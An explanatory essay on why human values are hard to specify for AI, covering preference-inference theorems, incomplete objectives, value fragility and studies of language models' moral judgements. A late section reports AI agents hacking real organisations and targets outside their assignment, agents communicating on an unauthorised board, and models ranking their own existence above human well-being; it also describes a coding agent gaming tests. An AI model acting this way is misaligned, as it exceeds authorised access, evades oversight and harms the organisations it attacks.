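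Suppose the person is a smoker. At least four accounts of her values and rationality predict exactly the same smoking behaviour. She may value cigarettes and be perfectly rational. She may value her health but keep giving in to cravings. She may hate cigarettes and be perfectly anti-rational, always doing whatever she wants least. Or she may value nothing, and her planner may produce the same behaviour whatever the reward.

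The anti-rational account works for anyone. For every planner *p* there is a reversed planner −*p* that treats each reward function as if its sign were flipped. If both the planner and the reward change sign, the two changes cancel:

$$(-p)(-R) = p\big(-(-R)\big) = p(R) = \pi$$

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. Adding two minus signs makes a program only slightly longer, so *R* and −*R* are about equally simple. Some absurd accounts are even simpler than the sensible one. For example, an observer can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, then assume a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. This account requires little more than a description of the behaviour, which every other account must also contain.

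Armstrong and Mindermann expect the sensible account to be longer because it has to describe people's biases exactly. In the social security experiment, it would have to explain why the numbers influenced bids for chocolate more than bids for wine. They argue for this but do not prove it. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol. But the tie between *R* and −*R* would remain even if the sensible account were short, and it is a serious problem by itself, because a machine that got the sign wrong would work against everything the person cares about.

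This problem differs from the usual difficulties of inferring rewards from behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves a rational person's choices unchanged, but this is harmless because the ranking of outcomes also stays the same. If two different rewards lead a rational person to the same choices in one setting, observing the person in other settings can distinguish the rewards. When the person's rationality is unknown, even observing more settings may never distinguish them.

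An observer can break the tie with what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which say what counts as roughly rational or which rewards are likely. The most common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta R(b)}}, \qquad \beta > 0$$

If two options differ by 1 in reward and *β* is 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time. Reversing the rewards and setting *β* to −1 gives the same 73%, so it is the requirement that *β* be positive that excludes the anti-rational account. But the model treats mistakes as random, so a woman who smokes twenty cigarettes a day and wishes she didn't will look like someone who loves smoking.

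A more detailed approach is to assume that people have particular biases. Owain Evans and colleagues (2015) built programs that infer a person's preferences together with a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Such a program could infer that the smoker values her health if it had the right list of biases. Researchers could also trust what she says about her regrets, but they would have to assume that people usually report their regrets sincerely. The theorem applies to speech too, because an anti-rational planner could make her say the opposite of what she wants. People's reports are also imperfect evidence, since people judge their own values and rationality differently when the order of the questions changes.

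Brain recordings might help, since the theorem concerns behaviour alone. If a brain cell fires more for the juice a monkey usually chooses, that is evidence about the planner and counts against an account in which the monkey hates that juice. But the observer still has to assume that the signal represents liking. Evolution could also be used to infer values, by treating apparent biases as sensible ways of pursuing ancestral goals, but this would confuse what people want with what natural selection favoured. Contraception shows that the two differ.

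People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. The theorem shows that a machine needs such assumptions too, but not how many would be enough. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists this limit on deducing preferences as proven. It groups the limit with problems in which different hidden structures produce identical data, separately from problems that merely take too much computation. The survey lists the thesis about whether ethics can be codified in rules as unproven. That thesis is closer to what people usually mean when they say that no formula can capture human values.

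### An objective with something missing

A designer who can't write or infer the whole function might write part of it and hope that the rest doesn't matter much. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when this goes wrong. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a robot maximises an objective that includes only some of them.

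Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four scores, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designer tells the robot to maximise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the site starts with low scores for these and high scores for the others, and no score can fall below zero. The robot might then take it through these stages:

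| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Robot's objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot improves the site as its designer hoped, and by the halfway point the site is as good as it can be. A designer who stopped checking then would have seen only improvement. After that, every gain in the objective makes the site worse. The robot reduces diversity only because doing so brings in a little more revenue, and it can keep doing this as long as any diversity remains.

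The damage here is limited because the scores stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be unlimited under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, some attribute omitted from the objective must be able to fall very low. The first condition holds, for example, when extra revenue matters less as revenue grows, while the loss of well-being still matters. If both conditions hold, every incomplete objective eventually leads to disaster, whatever method the robot uses.

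The model assumes that the attributes compete for resources. They often do, but some omitted goods improve along with the ones in the objective. A machine that makes cars lighter to save fuel will also reduce wear on the roads, even if its designer never thought about roads. The theorem also concerns a robot that keeps optimising indefinitely. It doesn't show that a weak optimiser with a good objective does harm, and in the middle row of the table such an optimiser does good.

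Two remedies work within the model. One is to forbid the robot to change anything its objective doesn't mention. The robot then can't make the website worse, but it can't improve it either, because keeping diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no resources to raise revenue or engagement. The other remedy is to keep updating the objective. This guarantees some improvement if the objective always covers the attributes that matter most at the moment, and the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

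Combining the two works best. The designer tells the robot to maximise revenue plus diversity and leave the other attributes unchanged, which brings both to 5. Doing the same for engagement and well-being then brings the site to its best possible total of 20. The designer never has to write down more than two attributes at a time. But this method requires someone to know which attributes currently matter most and least, and it requires the robot to leave even unlisted attributes unchanged and not to resist having its objective changed.

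Contracts between people involve a similar compromise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that a contract covering every eventuality is usually impossible or too costly to write, so the parties often leave it incomplete and plan to renegotiate when they know more. It recommends that AI researchers likewise assume some divergence from human utility and design for it.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) applies the idea to firms, using an economic model in which an AI agent values its employer's profits but also its score on a task that nobody authorised. A coding agent, for example, may get credit for passing a test today even if the firm later loses the income from the software. When such losses become more likely, useful work is worth less to the agent but the test score keeps its value, so the agent diverts more effort to the score. The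 omission therefore matters most when the firm is already at risk of losing that income.

### How fragile value is

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that a future shaped by goals that did not inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. He argues that losing a single dimension of value could be enough to cause this. A mind that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay one ideal experience forever. One that cared about the feeling of discovery but not about actual discoveries might live in a permanent illusion. One that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed, though Yudkowsky says he does not know whether that is possible.

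Yudkowsky argues that boredom is a particular product of human evolution, not a trait of every intelligent being, as some people expect. Most possible agents, he argues, would explore only until further search was no longer worthwhile, then repeat the best thing they had found.

*An even deeper atheism*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines whether a general argument supports this. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with observing that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific ways of getting values slightly wrong. Removing consciousness is a large change to a value system, even if it takes only one line. Many small changes might do little harm; for example, a mind that liked repetition slightly more than people do might just have a favourite song.

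Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith knows of. A slightly wrong utility function may agree with the true one across ordinary options. But an extreme optimiser searches a far larger range of options, where the agreement may break down. The option that the wrong function scores highest may then be no better than a random one, and if most random arrangements of matter are worthless, the result will be too. Carlsmith says the argument is not airtight, because it leaves unexplained when and why the agreement breaks down.

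A simple model shows how much depends on that. Suppose the wrong score *S* is the true value *T* plus an independent error *E*. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected true value of an option with score *s* is

$$E[T \mid S = s] = s\,\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

If value and error vary equally, half of any increase in the score is real, however hard the machine optimises, so it still increases true value despite the wasted effort. If the error instead has heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and the expected true value falls back towards the average. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved related results for language model training. Whether value is fragile thus depends partly on the kind of errors in a specification, which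 nobody has measured for human values.

A utility function for human values would also depend on how the parts of value combine. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) includes the possibility that value is a product of factors. If five equally weighted factors each reach 80% of their best level, their sum also reaches 80% of its maximum, but their product reaches only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If one factor is zero and the other four are at their best, the sum is still 80%, but the product is zero. Yudkowsky's example of a world without consciousness fits a product, since nothing else seems to make up for the loss. Other values look more like terms in a sum. For example, a world without music would be poorer but would still have much of its value.

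Carlsmith mainly objects that the argument also applies to people. Some of his friends would be content with endless bliss in a simulated world, which is one of the futures Yudkowsky regards as worthless. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but they would build very different worlds if each maximised their principles without limit. If small differences in values are fatal under extreme optimisation, most people should fear one another's ideal futures almost as much as a machine's. People might agree after reflection, but Carlsmith regards that as a convenient assumption that nobody has given much evidence for.

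He does not conclude that other people's values are worthless, because he thinks many people would create a good future. If they would, the argument from fragility probably proves too much. He also doubts that it is wise to judge people or machines by what they would do with unchecked power over everything. Nearly all actual cooperation is between people whose values differ somewhat and who can stop one another from going to extremes.

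### Chess and the size of the search

Heylighen argues more generally that a complete utility function is impossible because no computer could evaluate all the possibilities. He notes that a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns. That makes 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible lines of play, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Real life has even more possibilities than chess.

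The goal of chess nevertheless fits in a sentence: attack the opponent's king so that it cannot escape. A complete utility function for chess gives 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and a short program can apply it to any finished game. The number of possible games makes the best move hard to find, but it doesn't make the goal longer or less exact.

Good chess doesn't require a long list of values, though it once seemed to. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions by about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, but only as a means of choosing moves. David Silver and colleagues (2018) gave their program AlphaZero just the rules, and it learned to judge positions by playing against itself. It became stronger than any human player while examining a minute fraction of the possible games. A system with a fixed goal therefore doesn't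 have to search everything, although chess, unlike life, has fixed rules and a definite end.

Heylighen can't conclude that a goal is unspecifiable just because the search for ways to reach it is hard. He must also assume that no rule much shorter than a list of outcomes can give the value of each one. His examples don't show this. He points out that someone who replaces wood with metal to avoid termites will have to deal with rust, but that is an interaction between physical causes. The owner wants a building that stays up, and termites and rust are both bad because they threaten that. For the assumption to hold, there would have to be interactions in what people value, so numerous and irregular that no general rule covered them. For example, 300 yes-or-no features have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations, and nobody could specify the value of every combination if each value were unrelated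 to the rest.

People could not hold such values either. A person's judgement of any outcome comes from a brain of limited size. On the earlier estimate, a list of its connections takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes, and recording their strengths and the state of the body would add more. That is far too much to write out by hand, but much less than a table with 10⁹⁰ entries. A copy of all this information would specify how the person would judge each outcome they could understand. It would also include their biases and their mood at the time, without distinguishing these from their values.

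## What language models have learned of human values

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, picks up human judgements from what people have written, so capturing how people judge things does not require copying a whole brain. If a user asks whether it was wrong to break a promise to drive an injured stranger to hospital, the model will usually answer that it was not and give reasons, although no programmer wrote a rule about promises.

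### Judgements that nobody wrote down

Developers begin by training the model to predict text. The model receives a passage up to some point and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the total

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where *x_t* is the token the writer actually used. A token that the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the total, and one that it gave 1% adds 4.6. Weights that capture why people write what they write therefore do better than weights that capture only grammar. Someone who tells an advice column that her sister secretly sold their mother's ring will probably go on to complain of unfairness, and a model predicts this better if its weights encode what people resent.

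Heylighen gives the example of a sentence that begins "Killing innocent people is", which a language model is far more likely to continue with "evil" than with "a type of motor sport". He reasons that authors mostly write what their readers will find morally acceptable, so a model that learns to continue their texts learns their values along with their knowledge. This understates how much cruelty the texts contain. Novels, trial records and internet forums are full of it, but they also contain people's judgments of it, which the model learns too.

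A model trained only to predict text will continue a racist speech as readily as a sermon, so developers train it further on human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that fits their choices. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward model is built on the assumption that raters' choices reflect their preferences with some random error, so if raters tend to pick flattering answers, those answers get high scores. Smart and colleagues note that some newer methods omit the reward model but still use the same kind of comparison.

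The feedback itself contains little information about values. Long Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train a forerunner of ChatGPT, and these raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But developers usually build the reward model from the language model, so the reward model starts with everything the language model learned from text. The raters' choices mainly determine which of the many attitudes in that text the finished chatbot will express.

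### Barnett's argument

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long illustrated the difficulty of specifying values with stories about wishes. In one, a man wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and a wish-granting device throws her out of it. Nate Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

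In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 had made one of these worries look exaggerated. The worry was about value identification, MIRI's term for producing an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett accepted that MIRI had never expected a very intelligent machine to be ignorant of human values, but a machine that understood them might still lie about them or keep silent. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers about right and wrong to anybody who asked, and usually did what users meant instead of what they literally typed. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes, but he thought that similar models would soon judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and that developers could use their answers as the missing function.

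Description length makes it clearer how much this achieves. Let *V* be the function that people want and *M* a trained language model. Apart from a small overhead,

$$K(V) \le K(M) + K(V \mid M)$$

where *K*(*V*) is the description length of *V*, and *K*(*V* | *M*) is the length of the extra instructions that somebody who already has *M* needs in order to specify *V*. If the model's answers are right, the extra instructions can be as short as "ask the model whether this outcome is good". The model itself is long. Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, or about 180 times as much as a human genome. So Barnett's argument leaves the complexity of value thesis standing, as he acknowledged. He thought it showed only that a machine has to learn human values because nobody can program them by hand.

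Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligent machine to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what the machine prefers, and that the complexity of human values mattered because a detailed set of values is harder to get into a machine's preferences than a single bit. Another commenter noted that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, but that nobody thinks it solves the problem. Barnett's defenders answered that the person on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model could be part of the machine that makes the decisions.

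The function itself may also not be good enough. A model trained on approval predicts what people would approve of, and people can approve of a future that sounds wonderful when described but would be miserable to live in. Ordinary questions seldom raise such cases, but a powerful optimiser might well find them. Matching an average person's judgement is therefore enough for giving advice, but possibly not for choosing among all the futures a machine could bring about.

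The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Barnett was right that engineers now have a usable source of value judgements that nobody had to write out, and that they got it well before any superintelligence, but his critics were right that this doesn't settle how a machine will act. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a position in between. It argues that knowing what honesty means doesn't make anyone honest, but that the concept is more likely to shape the motives of today's models because they acquire it very early in their development, whereas early humans had no concept of genetic fitness.

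### Agreement with human moral judgements

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2023) had an earlier OpenAI model rate 464 situations from psychology experiments for how moral they were, and its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. Some of that agreement is easy to get because the situations ranged from kindness to murder. Some of the experiments may also have been in the model's training text.

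Advice on difficult cases is a harder test. Dillion and colleagues (2025) took 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times* by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had 900 Americans compare his advice with GPT-4o's. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure how convincing the advice was, and training on human feedback favors convincing answers. Heylighen cites studies in which recent chatbots reach the highest stages of Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development. These call for the same caution, because the scale scores the reasons people give, and a text predictor learns to imitate such reasons.

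Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found a weakness that ratings of this kind would miss. They gave realistic dilemmas to four models and to a representative sample of Americans. The models preferred inaction more strongly than the people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse depending on whether the question was about stopping something or carrying on, and a user who asked only once would not notice. The researchers traced these biases largely to the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

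### Whether models have consistent preferences

Agreement with people on average doesn't mean that a model's judgements fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 models with 500 written outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They repeated the questions with the order reversed, then fitted a utility with mean *μ* and variance *σ*² to each outcome:

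$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes would form a cycle (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, *z* over *x*) fell below 1%, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger, and that some of these values are alarming. For instance, some models ranked their own existence above human well-being.

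However, the method could not have detected preferential gaps, because a model that may answer only A or B cannot answer that neither is better, and the researchers treated remaining inconsistencies as noise. They also asked about hypothetical outcomes rather than observing choices with consequences. A model could produce a well-ordered ranking by predicting how good each outcome would sound to most people.

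Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the rankings hold when the task changes. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, sometimes asking the question alone and sometimes telling the model that it was writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order stayed much the same, which supports what Mazeika and colleagues found. But rankings within a subject shifted considerably, and the median change in exchange rates between outcomes was a factor of 2.47. For example, one life saved in one region might count for as much as four in another when the model writes a school essay, and as much as ten when it writes a news article. Rewording the question had much smaller effects.

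People also write differently for a teacher than for an online forum without changing their values, and a model that scripts a video has to write on behalf of the person who will read it out. Some of the shifts may therefore reflect what such texts usually contain. Even so, they make it hard for a developer to predict from one test what the model will do in another setting.

*From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), which maps models' answers onto the moral foundations, found that asking each question in several wordings exposed contradictions that a single wording missed. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which models' stated preferences differed substantially from those their decisions revealed.

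Many programs now also use a language model to estimate what a particular person wants, and then act on the estimate. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates are consistent with each other. For example, if a model estimates that someone would pay $25 for a lamp and $10 for a mug, it should also estimate that the person would be indifferent between the lamp and the mug plus $15. The models' answers were so inconsistent that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. People fail similar tests, since they usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Even so, a program that fits a utility function to the models' answers and maximises it will act as if those answers were consistent.

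### Values in real conversations

Test questions rarely resemble what people ask chatbots. Saffron Huang and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, started with 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week of February 2025. They kept the roughly 308,000 in which Claude's reply involved a judgement and not just facts, and used another copy of Claude to label the values in the replies. The labels covered 3,307 different values. The most common included helpfulness, professionalism and transparency, but many appeared mainly in particular settings, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice and historical accuracy in discussions of disputed events.

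In 28% of these conversations, Claude strongly supported the values that users expressed. It offered a different way of looking at them in about 7%. It resisted them in 3%, mostly when users wanted something harmful. Claude was not an ideal judge of its own conduct, because a judge may miss blind spots that it shares with the model it is judging. Still, the study shows why a list of ten values would describe the model's conduct poorly, since two replies can both count as helpful even if one tells a user to leave her husband and the other tells her to wait.

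### Whose values

Mohammad Atari, Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2023) gave World Values Survey questions to an OpenAI model and compared its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The further a country was from the United States culturally, the less its people's answers resembled the model's, with a correlation of −0.70. The training text partly explains this, since about 93% of the words in the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, were English.

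Later work suggests that the skew is hard to measure. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models rank films, cites Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell's (2025) finding that scores for cultural alignment vary greatly with the format and wording of the questions. Trhlik and colleagues re-examined an audit of one OpenAI model that had found a consistent bias towards rich Western countries. They asked their five models to compare 15 countries on matters of taste, such as which has the more interesting culture, and on two matters of fact. On the questions of taste, French, Chinese and American models all tended to favour poorer countries. The average gap between the rich and poor groups also changed by 1.9 places in the ranking from one writing task to another. Every model ranked rich countries relatively higher when given the bare question, the format most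 audits use.

However, a model could favour a country without sharing its values. It could rate Kenya's culture above Switzerland's and still answer questions about obedience in children as a Californian would. The newer results therefore cast doubt on any single score for cultural bias, but they do not show that the skew Atari and colleagues found has disappeared.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Zoshak and Dew which found that Western ethical theories dominated the design of artificial moral agents. The paper's own review covered only research in English and excluded 13 papers in other languages.

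### A constitution that relies on judgement

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a long document in ordinary prose that the company uses in training. Anthropic asks Claude to take words such as "good" and "ethical" in their usual sense, without special definitions, and so relies on what the model has already learned from text. Gandhi's mother similarly relied on her son's understanding of the word "meat" when she made him promise not to eat it.

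Anthropic prefers judgement to rules because nobody can foresee every case, and a rule followed rigidly where it makes no sense does harm. It also worries that a model trained on a narrow rule might learn something broader. If developers train a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't help the person, the model might learn to put protecting itself from blame ahead of the user's needs in general. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable, that outsiders can more easily check whether a model follows them, and that users find it harder to talk a model out of them.

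Claude's constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. A mistake in those cases could be so harmful that Anthropic values reliability more than getting a rare exception right. In all other cases, Claude's conduct depends mostly on how the model interprets the text, and if training has given it poor judgement, better wording may not fix that.

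### Acquired preferences and inherent values

Heylighen holds that language models have acquired preferences but no inherent values. The preferences count as values in his broad sense of systematic preferences, but they aren't inherent because nothing in the model depends on them. An animal's preferences serve its autopoiesis, or self-maintenance, and it dies if they fail it badly, whereas a model loses nothing by giving bad advice. He thinks a model's preferences therefore lack the persistence and force of an animal's.

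*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. The researchers first worked out how each model ranked various outcomes, then gave it a task and told it that either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome would follow. Other models compared the results without knowing which outcome had been promised, and the researchers added comparisons to check that the tasks and the judges could register a difference in effort. The work was no better when the promised outcome ranked higher. A hungry mouse, by contrast, will enter a place that smells of a predator to get food. The experiment supports Heylighen's distinction, at least for preferences elicited by asking models to choose between descriptions.

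Heylighen draws a bolder conclusion about behaviour, that models will take acceptable steps by default. Models pick each step for its plausibility in context, he argues, and a broad set of learned values, including ethical ones, determines what is plausible. In his view, a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He allows that a model might, for example, resort to blackmail to save a user's job, but he expects further training and safeguards to prevent such obvious wrongs.

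Events in the summer of 2026 went against that expectation. In July, AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks by running programs) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly.

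These agents had been told to hack, so Heylighen could reply that breaking into a computer was a plausible next step. It was, but his argument doesn't account for the difference between plausible and acceptable steps. The two often coincide in a conversation about paperclips, but in a hacking exercise a plausible step can be unacceptable. Training that rewards agents for completing tasks can widen this difference, because it favours steps that work over steps that a typical author would write. If the faulty set-up made real systems look like part of the exercise, some of the breaches at Anthropic may also have come from a mistake about the facts.

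The UK's AI Security Institute later ran a more controlled test, entirely in simulation and with OpenAI's misuse filters off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. Astra may have completed more attacks partly because it is better at hacking, so the difference doesn't measure a change in values. But a rate of nearly a third is hard to reconcile with the idea that models take acceptable steps by default.

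METR's findings fit another of Heylighen's claims better. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, and METR's account doesn't suggest that they wanted to survive or dominate. They evidently caused harm without any such inherent drive. The incidents also support Yudkowsky's side of the argument with Barnett, since a chatbot asked whether it may break into a company's computers during a test would almost certainly say no.

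### Whether a model could suffer

Heylighen also concludes that language models have no feelings. On his account, to feel something is to experience a situation as good or bad for one's own continued existence, and a model has no existence to maintain. It is active only while it processes an input. If it writes that a remark makes it anxious, its weights stay the same, and deleting the conversation removes every trace of the anxiety. A robot body wouldn't change this, because metal and plastic do not need constant upkeep as living tissue does.

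Heylighen's argument depends on a theory of sentience that many philosophers and scientists reject. Functionalists hold that feelings depend on how a system processes information, not on what it is made of or whether it maintains itself. Heylighen uses global workspace theory to explain conscious choice, but some of that theory's supporters think a machine could have such a workspace. The missing trace is also weak evidence that models don't feel, since a patient given a drug that blocks memory may feel pain during an operation and not remember it. Heylighen may be right about today's models, but his argument will persuade only people who already think that feeling requires a living or self-maintaining body.

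### What text leaves out

Bodily states are mostly missing from what people write. A model can learn from medical textbooks what leptin does, but not how much of it a particular user has this morning. It also couldn't tell from a message about loving casinos that a Parkinson's drug caused the writer's craving. In such cases the model lacks facts about the person's body more than it lacks values, and a medical record or a sensor could supply those facts.

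People also leave out what everyone around them takes for granted. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme (2013) found that a large body of text mentioned people murdering more often than people breathing. A model that judged importance by frequency would wrongly rank murder above breathing. Larger models make fewer crude mistakes like this because they can infer what writers left unsaid from other passages, but that works less well for a custom that no local writer thought to explain.

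The most serious omission is people who write little or nothing. UNESCO estimates that roughly 740 million people aged 15 and over cannot read and write. Much of what a model can learn about the Hadza or the women of Yasawa comes from visiting researchers who wrote in English and chose the questions. Developers could pay people in such places to judge a model's answers aloud, but Smart and colleagues found that alignment researchers were instead replacing human raters with language models. Even a Hadza rater comparing two answers about sharing meat would still be choosing between sentences that a model had put together largely from other people's writing.
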